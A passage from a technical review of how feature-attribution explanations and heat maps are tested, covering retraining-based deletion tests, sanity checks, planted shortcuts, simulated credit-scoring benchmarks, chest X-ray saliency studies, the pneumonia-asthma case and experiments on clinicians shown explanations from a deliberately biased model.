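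Hooker and colleagues couldn't explain why squaring before averaging helped so much, since squaring a single map helped only slightly. They noticed that the two successful methods tended to delete whole objects, while the others deleted pixels scattered across the image.

### Why the test needs a new network

Earlier deletion tests skipped the third step and ran the original network on the altered images. That network was not trained on photographs in which most pixels have the same flat colour, so it may fail because the images are unfamiliar, whichever pixels are missing. On ImageNet, the network's accuracy is about 77% with all pixels in place. When 90% of the pixels are deleted at random, accuracy falls to 0.5% for the original network but only to about 63% for a new network trained on images with the same kind of damage. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came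 from the unfamiliarity of the images. The three common methods had looked quite good in tests without retraining.

The 63% also shows how much information pixels share. A tenth of them, chosen at random, is enough to recognise most of the objects.

Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the explanation describes the original network, not the new one. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. A model uses only feature 1, and an explanation correctly ranks feature 1 first. The researchers delete feature 1 and train a new model, which uses the same information in feature 2 and predicts just as well. ROAR would count the correct explanation as a failure. The same problem arises when height is recorded in both centimetres and inches, and photographs contain many such duplicates.

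Deleting features without retraining the model can go wrong for a similar reason. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that returns 1 when either of two features is on. If both are on, deleting the first doesn't change the output, so that feature looks useless.

### Blurred heat maps score better

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) suggests why deleting whole objects helped. The critique compares two random ways of deleting pixels from bird photographs, one that removes scattered pixels and one that removes a single rectangle in a random place. Neither depends on the network.

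| Share of the image deleted | Predictive accuracy, scattered pixels | Predictive accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 30% | 73% | 44% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 70% | 68% | 17% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

A network can fill in scattered gaps from the neighbouring pixels, but it can't recover a bird's head that is missing altogether. ROAR would therefore rate the random rectangle as a much better explanation than the random pixels, although both are worthless.

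Song and colleagues then blurred real heat maps before using them to delete pixels. A blur filter works on the finished map and has no access to the image or the network, so it can't add information about what the network uses, a principle that information theorists call the data processing inequality. Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three shares of deleted pixels. Another filter, which replaces each score with the highest one nearby, improved it in 74. The counts were slightly higher, 78 and 76, for ROAD, a later variant of the test that other researchers designed to remove some of its biases. Without any added blur, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation between methods in predictive accuracy on ROAR.

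They also construct a case where an explanation with no information about the model gets the best possible score. Suppose there are two features and only the first determines the outcome. An explanation that reports which feature a model relies on will sometimes rank the second one first. Deleting the second feature does not make a retrained model less accurate, so the explanation scores badly. A fixed list that always ranks the first feature first scores perfectly, whichever feature the model relies on.

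The 76 comparisons show how often the result improved but not by how much, and some of the differences were small. The findings for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive. All the experiments used images, in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other far more than neighbouring columns in a table of loan data do. Song and colleagues want researchers to keep using ROAR and to report the smoothness of the maps along with the scores.

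The critique weakens the favourable results from 2018 more than the unfavourable ones. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad mark compact areas, and even randomly chosen compact areas get good results, so the two methods' success is weak evidence that they describe the network accurately. The poor results of the three common methods are harder to attribute to this bias, because they did worse than scattered random pixels, which don't benefit from smoothness. But those results don't prove that the three methods are inaccurate, because the original network may have relied on exactly the pixels they marked while the new network used neighbouring pixels instead. The 2018 finding shows only that pixels with high scores from these methods weren't especially hard to replace. A hospital needs a different test to find out whether a heat map shows what its own network used.

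### Scrambling the network

An explanation of a network should at least change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. They also trained a network on images whose labels had been shuffled. It memorised the wrong labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but such a network does no better than guessing on new images. A map that looks the same for this network and for a properly trained one can't be showing anything about how images relate to their labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans whose diagnoses are randomly reassigned, where an explanation that stays the same can't have been explaining the diagnosis.

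Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, and their maps hardly changed even when every layer of the network was random. These maps look convincing because they resemble the output of an edge detector, and the outline of a bird seems like a good reason to label an image a bird, even when the network's weights are random.

With Integrated Gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird after the researchers had randomised many layers, and measures of visual similarity stayed high. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a feature counts for or against the label, changed almost immediately, and someone who only looked at the picture would have missed this.

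Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images may have caused the failures. If a photograph shows a single centred object, even an untrained network may respond mainly to that object, so the maps for the trained and untrained networks can look alike without any fault in the method. They designed tasks where this couldn't happen. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop marked the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one, so it passed the check. The plain gradient also passed. They conclude that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

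Passing the sanity checks doesn't prove that a map is accurate. Gradient maps pass them, yet do worse than randomly chosen pixels under ROAR. An accurate map must be sensitive to the network, but a map could change completely with every network and still mark the wrong pixels each time. Researchers sometimes conclude more from a pass than the check can establish. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, introduces a new kind of image network, finds that its maps change a great deal when the network is randomised, and takes this as a sign that the marked regions are the ones the model uses.

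### Planting a feature the network must use

Hospitals want accurate heat maps because they could reveal when a network relies on a shortcut. For example, if a cancer centre prints a timestamp on its X-rays and a general hospital doesn't, a network could learn that the timestamp predicts cancer. Engineers hope that a heat map would expose such a shortcut, and Zhou and colleagues tested whether it does by creating shortcuts on purpose.

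Adding a stamp to all the cancer images isn't enough to test a heat map, because the network might ignore the stamp and look at the tumours. An earlier test matched dogs and birds with particular backgrounds, but researchers found that a network could succeed with the animal alone or the background alone, so nobody could say which one a correct heat map should mark. To avoid this problem, they took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original photographs predicted the label. Then they altered only the images with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its colours. A network that classifies over 95% of such images correctly has to be using the alteration.

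They trained 100 networks in this way, and 70% of them passed the 95% mark. For those, practically all the importance should fall inside the altered region. None of the five methods they tried, which included LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, but when the region covered 40% of the image, an average of only 69% of the importance it assigned fell inside, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods were often better at marking a watermark that was present than at showing that a network had given a negative answer because the watermark was missing. SHAP improved as the watermark became easier to see, but engineers most need help with watermarks that are hard to see.

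The 100% requirement is strict, because a viewer sees the brightest patch of a heat map first and might well notice a watermark that received only two thirds of the total importance. But a viewer who doesn't know about the shortcut also sees the other third, spread over the bird's feathers, and can easily invent an explanation based on it.

In real data, a shortcut usually competes with genuine evidence. Zhou and colleagues simulated this by leaving some labels correct. Suppose 70% of the labels still match the species. A network is then right 50% of the time with no information, at most 70% with the bird alone and 100% with the alteration. The Shapley rule then gives

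alteration: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.7)] = 0.4

bird: ½ × [(0.7 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.1

so the alteration should get at least 80% of the importance. As more labels matched the species, this share should be free to fall. SHAP showed a clear decline for watermarks but not for the other alterations, although the method is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

An experiment on text gave similar results. The team took beer reviews, assigned labels at random and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The network they trained got over 97% right, so it must have used the articles. Some researchers explain a network's output by its attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the network's internal summary of a text. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Models built to select a few words and classify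 the text from those alone found nearly all the articles. But when the team added a second set of articles that had no relation to the label, the models sometimes selected those too, which would mislead a reader about which words mattered.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a heat-map method before anyone relies on it. Developers plant a shortcut of the kind they fear, such as a timestamp, train a network that has to use it, and check whether the method finds it. This test won't reveal unknown shortcuts, but a method that misses a planted timestamp can't be relied on to find a real one. Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings can't replace the test, because a network may reach the same answer as a doctor by using different features.

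### Simulated tables and the choice of yardstick

Credit scoring mostly uses tables of data, which researchers can generate entirely themselves. In June 2026, two Bank of England staff members, Cickovic and Serafino, simulated tables with 50,000 rows and 50 features for *Explainability in machine learning*, a post that gives their own views and not the Bank's. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and mildly correlated in the other, with a median correlation of about 0.2, which they consider typical of credit data. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network, then applied SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. They repeated this 500 times and compared each ranking of features with the ranking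 by true weights. An agreement of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

With independent features, agreement was close to 1 for all the methods. With correlated features, the median agreement for the top ten features was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. Features among the three most important sometimes dropped out of the top ten.

The explanations appear poor for credit scoring, but Cickovic and Serafino compare them with the process that generated the data, which may differ from what a fitted model uses. If income and monthly spending are correlated and only income affects default, a random forest may still split on spending in many of its trees. An accurate explanation of that forest would then give spending some importance, and the study would count this as an error. The linear regression should closely match the process that generated the data,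 since 50,000 rows are enough to recover the weights closely when the correlations are mild. For the other models, readers cannot tell from the agreement figure how much of the gap comes from the explanation and how much from the model. The study is therefore good evidence against using these rankings to learn what causes default, but weaker evidence that a refused applicant would receive the wrong reasons for her score.

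In an older experiment, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested explanations on models that add up separate terms. Each term depends on one feature or a small group, so they could read its contribution directly from the model. Where a term combined several features, they compared its value with the sum of the explanation's scores for those features. They trained such models on real data, including home-equity credit lines, and measured the error as a distance between the explanation's list of contributions and the model's, with 0 for lists in exactly the same proportions. On the credit data, the error was at most 0.003 for SHAP, 0.193 or 0.949 for LIME, depending on the model, and over 0.75 for partial dependence.

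SHAP's near-perfect result follows largely from its definition, since in an additive model the marginal version is meant to recover each term's difference from its average. A conditional version did worse than the marginal one on the datasets where the two researchers could run it, with errors between 0.111 and 0.209. This surprised them, but a gap is to be expected because conditional scores aren't meant to match the model's own terms.

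In 2,000 artificial models, all the explanation methods became less accurate as the number of features grew and as more of them interacted. Carmichael and Scheirer note that ordinary neural networks contain more interactions than their test models did. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that, for rich classes of models, even exact feature contributions wouldn't reliably show an applicant whether a change would raise or lower her score.

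### A 2026 benchmark without an overall winner

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compares five methods on simulated tabular datasets and two real ones. Katakam works at the credit company Credit Karma and proposes one of the five methods, also called AGOP-IxG. It multiplies each feature's distance from its average by a gradient, after filtering out directions in which the model's output rarely varies across the training data. Each simulated dataset has 20 features, of which only five or six affect the outcome. The outcome depends on weighted sums in the linear task, on squares, products and waves in the sparse task, and mostly on products of two features in the interaction task. The table below gives each method's rank agreement with the true importance, followed by the share of importance it assigned to features with no effect.

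| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 / 7% | 0.52 / 24% | 0.53 / 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64 / 16% | 0.51 / 41% | 0.47 / 50% |
| LIME | 0.70 / 17% | 0.36 / 62% | 0.23 / 63% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 / 25% | 0.40 / 45% | 0.43 / 53% |
| Input × gradient | 0.52 / 30% | 0.40 / 46% | 0.43 / 54% |

AGOP-IxG leads in this table, but LIME was best at picking the top features in the linear task, and SHAP was slightly ahead in the sparse one. LIME's decline is expected, since it fits a straight line to a curved surface. On the interaction task, only about half of the features that even the best method ranked in its top six belonged there, compared with 30% for guessing. The best method's score is the closest figure in these experiments to the share of correct explanations needed for a cost-benefit calculation, and it is far below the 83.3% that broke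 even in the earlier example.

The ranking of methods is less certain than it looks because Katakam, like the Bank of England staff, judges explanations against the formula behind the data and not against the trained network. He excludes cases that the network got wrong, since it may have used features outside the formula there, but it can also use such features in cases it gets right. His networks classified all the training cases in the two harder tasks correctly even though the labels contained random noise, so they had memorised some of that noise, perhaps with the help of the irrelevant features. If so, some of the importance that SHAP gave to these features was accurate, and a filter that removes it brings the explanation closer to the formula but further from the network.

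The real data, on adults' incomes and credit card defaults, have no true formula to check against, so Katakam used ROAR, removing columns instead of pixels. The five methods' results were within about 2.5% of each other. Integrated Gradients came first on incomes and LIME on defaults, while AGOP-IxG came last on incomes and third on defaults. On the income data, networks sometimes predicted slightly better without the columns that the methods had ranked most important, probably because other columns held the same information.

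Speed may matter as much as these differences to a lender who has to explain every decision. SHAP took about 33 seconds to explain 1,000 cases, and AGOP-IxG took a tenth of a second or less.

### Predicting what the model will do

Simulated data cannot help a user choose between conflicting explanations of a single prediction, because the user needs to judge those particular explanations. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that predicts a person has diabetes, and four explanation methods that disagree about why. SHAP, for example, counts the person's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients counts it as evidence for diabetes.

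Researchers usually compare such explanations by changing the features they rank highest and measuring how much the model's output changes. Rawal and colleagues object that LIME and SHAP produce their scores by much the same procedure, so these tests can favour whichever method alters the inputs in the same way. They show that for many such tests, one could define an explanation method that is guaranteed to score best. Their alternative, AXE, takes an explanation's top features, finds real people with similar values for those features and checks whether the model gave them the same prediction. In the diabetes case, with four features and five similar people, SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4. Rawal and colleagues also warn that people can manipulate explanations to hide what a model uses.

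AXE uses only real cases, so it avoids impossible combinations of values, but it is less reliable when features are strongly correlated. If a model returns x1 and ignores x2, but the two are strongly correlated, people with similar x2 still get similar outputs. An explanation that wrongly named x2 could therefore score almost as well as the correct one. This may be harmless for a doctor who wants to anticipate the model's next prediction, but it is a serious fault for an auditor who has to find out whether the model uses a forbidden feature or only something related to it.

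## Medical images and patient records: explanations checked against radiologists and known errors

No known formula gives the true importance of each pixel in a chest X-ray, so researchers check explanations of medical models in other ways. They compare heat maps with outlines that radiologists have drawn around the disease, or they examine explanations of models with known faults. Outlines are available for thousands of images, while few faults are known, but the known faults are a better test of whether an explanation can protect a patient.

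### Heat maps compared with radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) is the standard comparison. Radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on images from CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. The researchers ran seven heat-map methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, on three common types of image network. Other radiologists marked the same images as a human benchmark.

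Saporta and colleagues used two metrics. One is intersection over union:

IoU = area inside both markings ÷ area inside at least one of them

If a radiologist outlines 10 squares of a grid and the heat map covers those 10 and 30 more, the IoU is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. The other metric, the hit rate, is more lenient. It is the share of maps whose brightest point falls inside the outline, so the broad map in this example could still count as a hit.

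All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, but it fell furthest short of the radiologists on small findings and those with complicated shapes. It matched the outlines more closely when the network was more confident.

Newer work has found much the same. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks and tested Grad-CAM on 520 findings from the CheXpert benchmark. The brightest point on the map fell inside the finding's outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121, a conventional image network, and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer design. When radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the outline for 88.8%, so even experts disagree on about one finding in nine. Results also varied widely between diseases.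 DenseNet-121's maps correctly located 96.4% of enlarged hearts on images from the hospital that supplied the training data, but only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening on images from two hospitals in Hanoi. *XBench* (2025), which tested seven models that match images with text, also reports reasonable results for large, well-defined findings and much worse ones for small or diffuse findings.

An enlarged heart is big and always in the same place, so a heat map could mark it correctly without depending on the particular image. A team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad checked for this in an audit accepted by the 2026 MICCAI conference on medical imaging. The team tested four vision-language models from 2025 or earlier, which take an image and a text prompt and produce text: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and the general-purpose LLaVA-1.5. It compared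 the models' heat maps with radiologists' markings on three public datasets and an extra sample of patients with a collapsed lung. It also compared the heat maps with simple anatomical templates, which show where a finding occurs on average.

On typical cases, the models' maps were no more accurate than the templates, according to a Russian press report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heat maps"). MAIRA-2 and MedGemma produced maps that depended on the image only when a finding was far from the average picture. A tie on typical cases doesn't prove that a model ignores the image, because the disease is usually near where the template marks it. But a high average overlap score is weak evidence that a model uses the image, since a map with no information about the patient could earn the same score.

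In a study of 124 cases, the automatic metric ranked MAIRA-2 first, but the two participating radiologists preferred MedGemma's maps. According to *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* in The New Indian Express, the team attributes this preference to radiologists' need to examine the area around an abnormality as well, to judge how far the disease extends. A broader map can therefore be more useful than a tight one, even though it scores lower on IoU. The team also found that the maps' locations became less accurate when it removed diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggests that the models may produce a diagnosis first and then use it to place the heat map. If he is right, the map illustrates the diagnosis but doesn't explain how the model reached it.

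### Why overlap with an outline can't establish accuracy

All these comparisons measure whether a heat map marks the disease. An accurate heat map marks whatever the model relied on, which may be something else. Suppose an X-ray shows both a tumour and a pacemaker lead:

| What the model relied on | What the map marks | Overlap with the radiologist's outline | Is the map accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
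| Tumour | Tumour | High | Yes |
| Lead | Lead | None | Yes |
| Lead | Tumour | High | No |
| Tumour | Lead | None | No |

Scoring by overlap gives the wrong result in the two middle rows, which matter most for safety. When the model relied on the lead, a map that marks the lead gets the lowest score, although it could prompt the hospital to withdraw the model. A map that marks the tumour instead gets the highest score and hides the fault. Saporta and colleagues acknowledged that they could hardly tell whether the model or the heat-map method was to blame for a poor result.

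*Cross-modal triage network* (2026) describes a model that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. Experts graded 116 of its heat maps, finding 54.3% acceptable and giving 31 (26.7%) the lowest grade, mostly because the maps marked pacemaker leads and other hardware. Those 31 maps were accurate warnings if the model really used the hardware to estimate urgency, perhaps because patients with implants tend to be sicker, and errors if it didn't. The grades don't show which. In a separate check on 100 cases, the model's urgency ratings hardly agreed with a radiologist's (0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so it is at least conceivable that the model relied on the wrong evidence.

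Optimising maps for overlap may make them less accurate. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) proposes PACE, which multiplies a classifier's map by a second signal that the classifier never had access to. According to the paper, this shifts the map towards whatever is abnormal in the image and away from the classifier's evidence. That may suit someone looking for disease, but an auditor of the classifier should not use such a map.

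To test a heat map's accuracy, researchers have to find out what the model depends on without using the map. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, hid chest X-rays patch by patch and recorded which patches changed the model's answer. They then compared this record with maps of the model's attention weights. For two conventional X-ray classifiers used as controls, the correlation was positive but weak, at 0.209 and 0.170. For variants of MedGemma and for another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, it was slightly negative, between −0.050 and −0.168, which means their attention maps tended to give slightly less weight to the regions that mattered more.

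LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, had a positive correlation of 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases, so hiding parts of the X-ray changed almost nothing. When a model answers from the wording of the question, any heat map over the image is misleading, even if it outlines the disease perfectly. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) also found models that can answer correctly without using the X-ray.

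Hiding patches has the same weakness as other deletion tests that don't retrain the model. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) uses the idea to select only cases in which the region that radiologists marked is shown to drive the model's prediction. In these cases, a map that misses the region is wrong about both the disease and the model, and the eleven methods tested often missed it. The test can't show whether a method would expose a model that relies on the wrong evidence, such as a pacemaker lead, because the selection excludes those cases.

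The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of a commercial radiology model, rejects overlap scores for another reason. It argues that a model can attend to the right region without its map tracing the exact edge of a lesion, and prefers the hit rate. It also shows that asking about a collapsed lung and about rib fractures gives different maps of the same image. The point about edges is fair, but a hit rate can't distinguish between the rows of the table any better than IoU can. Changing with the question is only a minimum requirement for a map, like passing the scrambling checks.

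### Can a heat map warn of a wrong diagnosis?

A doctor may not care how the model works in general, but she wants to know whether its output for this patient is wrong. She might hope that a wrong output comes with an odd-looking map. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 25,554 X-rays from Stanford, the two hospitals in Hanoi and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which also supplied their training data. Such a warning would have been useful, because between 47% and 66% of the findings that the two networks reported were false.

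They measured a map's plausibility by how strongly it concentrates on the chest:

enrichment = share of importance inside the chest region ÷ share of the image that the region covers

If the chest covers 60% of the image and receives 90% of the importance, enrichment is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1. Then they calculated how often a randomly chosen correct finding had a higher enrichment than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. They did the same with the network's confidence, the distance between its score and the threshold for reporting a finding. These are the results for DenseNet-121:

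| Hospital | Plausibility of the map | Confidence of the network |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

For the transformer, plausibility stayed between 0.522 and 0.536 everywhere. Adding plausibility to a warning system that already used confidence never raised the result by more than 0.011, even at the upper end of the uncertainty range.

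For DenseNet-121, the addition did harm in Hanoi. At NIH, among findings with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so a warning system tuned there treated concentration as a sign of error, whereas in Hanoi it was a sign that the finding was correct. A doctor who had learned at one hospital what a trustworthy map looks like could be misled at another. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of reported findings with the highest confidence lowered the share of false findings from 56.6% to 42.1%, while choosing half by plausibility lowered it only to 50.3%. At NIH, choosing half by plausibility raised the share from 63.6% to 64.8%.

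The maps may nevertheless have been fairly accurate. They changed when the researchers randomised the last layers, and for networks like DenseNet-121 there is an exact link between map and output. The last layer contains a number of feature grids Aₖ, each of which records how strongly some pattern is present at every position. The network averages each grid over all positions, multiplies the averages by weights wₖ and adds them up. Since averaging and adding can be done in either order,

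score = Σₖ wₖ × average(Aₖ) + constant = average(Σₖ wₖ Aₖ) + constant

The sum in the last bracket is the heat map, before Grad-CAM drops its negative values. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the map is a rearrangement of the score and provides no independent evidence about it. If the network mistakes the shadow of a rib for a nodule, an accurate map marks a plausible spot in the middle of the chest, even though the diagnosis is wrong.

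Their measure of plausibility is crude because it counts anything inside the chest as plausible. A radiologist who looks at the marked spot might do better, but it would take experiments on people to find out whether clinicians notice a faulty model when they see a heat map.

### The pneumonia model that counted asthma as protection

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of a readable explanation exposing a dangerous model. In the mid-1990s, an American project used patient records to train several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. The best scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple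 weighted sum.

The researchers had also trained a system that produced readable rules from the same data, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma raises the risk, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

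The records showed the risk for patients who received intensive care, but the hospital needed to know the risk for patients it sent home. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 11% of all pneumonia patients die but only 5% of those with asthma do, because they receive intensive care, and that 20% of those with asthma would die if treated at home. A model trained on the records would put their risk at 5%, rank them among the safest patients and recommend treating them at home. Following that recommendation would raise deaths among 1,000 such patients from 50 to 200. The usual test on held-out records would not have revealed the danger. The low estimate would have scored as accurate, because the asthma patients in those records had received intensive care too.

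The project's researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They preferred logistic regression, though it predicted less accurately, because they could read it. They could have corrected for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if hospitals also treated pregnant women with pneumonia more intensively, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects against death. The readable asthma rule came from a different model trained on the same data, and the researchers inferred from it that the networks had probably learned the same pattern.

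For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to pneumonia data, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a model that is both flexible and readable:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for selected pairs of features

Each f is a curve or a short list of values that a doctor can look at on its own. The terms showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk in this model too, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. A doctor can correct such a term by hand. Deleting asthma from the data before training would be less safe, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from related features. Readability did not reduce accuracy in this case, as the model ranked patients slightly better (0.858) than a random forest (0.846), but one dataset can't show that this holds in general.

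The asthma rule was understandable and accurate, and it was useful because it was medically implausible. Grading explanations by their agreement with medical knowledge would have counted against it, which is a difficulty for research on patient records. *MIMIC-IF* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2021) studied models that predict deaths in hospital from 43,005 intensive-care stays and 164 features. The researchers used ROAR to compare explanation methods, and ArchDetect came first for every model. As further support, they noted that ArchDetect had identified features critical for predicting death. Such agreement is reassuring if the models learned sound medicine, but judging methods by it would penalize one that correctly reported a pattern like the asthma rule.

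The same records give some reason to expect such patterns. Black and Hispanic patients were less likely to receive mechanical ventilation and, on average, spent less time on it. Meng and colleagues warn that several other factors could explain the difference. Still, when treatment varies between groups, a model without full treatment information can attribute the effects of treatment to the patients themselves.

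### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Image networks have learned shortcuts that have even less to do with the patient's body. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, combined X-rays from NIH, where 1.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% did. Because the rates differed so much, sorting the combined images by hospital alone gave a ranking score of 0.861 for detecting pneumonia.

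A network that the researchers trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time. Heat maps showed that its predictions were strongly influenced by the corners of the images, where technicians place a metal marker to indicate the patient's left or right side. A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

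In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) report similar shortcuts in networks meant to detect COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, many developers took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease. The networks did extremely well on images from the sources they had trained on and much worse on others. Heat maps often marked the side markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs. The researchers also swapped the markers between images and found that the networks' outputs changed. This is stronger evidence than heat maps alone because it directly tests whether the network depends on the marker.

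In both studies, the drop in predictive accuracy at other hospitals signalled a problem, and the heat maps helped explain it. A hospital with reliable diagnoses for a sample of its own patients can detect such a failure without any feature-importance explanation. Chapagai and colleagues did so when they moved DenseNet-121 from NIH to Stanford. The network correctly flagged 42.4% of patients with fluid in the lungs at NIH, but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still generally ranked these patients above those without the condition, so the remedy was probably a new threshold, which a heat map would not have suggested.

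### Prevented harm and missing cases

The asthma rule is good evidence that an accurate explanation can prevent harm. Researchers read it, understood it and kept a model with better test results away from patients. The X-ray cases support the weaker claim that heat maps can point engineers to a shortcut, which they then confirm by other means. None of these cases shows how often explanations succeed, because they became famous after somebody discovered the fault, and nobody has counted the models whose faults were missed on inspection. If a heat map highlights the lung while the network relies on the metal marker, a radiologist has no reason to investigate, so cases in which a wrong explanation hid a fault are the least likely to be published in a journal.

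There also appears to be no published case of a patient's injury being traced to a wrong feature-importance explanation. In medicine, the claim that wrong explanations seriously harm people therefore rests on near misses and on reasoning about what would have followed. The absence of a case is only weak evidence of safety. According to Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time*, some clinical practices were already using heat maps for quality assurance in 2022, when Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the CheXpert benchmark, warned that the maps weren't reliable enough to validate individual decisions. To trace an injury to one of these maps, an investigator would need a record of the map the doctor saw, a test showing that it misrepresented the model, and good reason to think the doctor would have acted differently without it.

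## Experiments on people who are given right and wrong explanations

Researchers can test how an explanation, such as a heat map, affects doctors' decisions by giving some doctors a case with the explanation and others the same case without it. Hospital records can't show what a doctor would have decided without the explanation. In an experiment, researchers can also choose cases in which they know the model is wrong.

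Three faults can occur in such an experiment. The prediction may be wrong, the explanation may be inaccurate, or the model may be bad even though the explanation is accurate, as when a heat map correctly shows that the model relied on a pacemaker lead. Hooker and colleagues warned about inaccurate explanations. Most experiments on people vary only whether the prediction is right, so they mainly show whether explanations help readers reject a wrong output.

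### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave written cases of acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without a model and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions.

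Without a model, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows changes from this baseline in percentage points. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how much each figure could vary by chance.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in correct diagnoses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
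| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models. The researchers trained it to predict a patient's age from the X-ray and then presented its output as the likelihood of pneumonia. Its heat maps marked the bones, whose density changes with age, rather than the lungs. These maps seem to have been accurate explanations of a bad model, so they should have been an ideal warning.

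The heat maps helped little, if at all. Their estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have undone nearly two thirds of the damage or made it slightly worse, but they clearly didn't undo all of it.

A bright patch on the spine shows that the model relied on that area, but not that it was estimating age. The clinician has to know what the patch means, notice that bones have little to do with pneumonia, and conclude that the prediction is worthless. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia was easier to catch because it stated the model's mistake in words. The people who caught it were also looking for faults in a model, whereas the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study were trying to diagnose a patient.

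### How much heat maps and importance scores add

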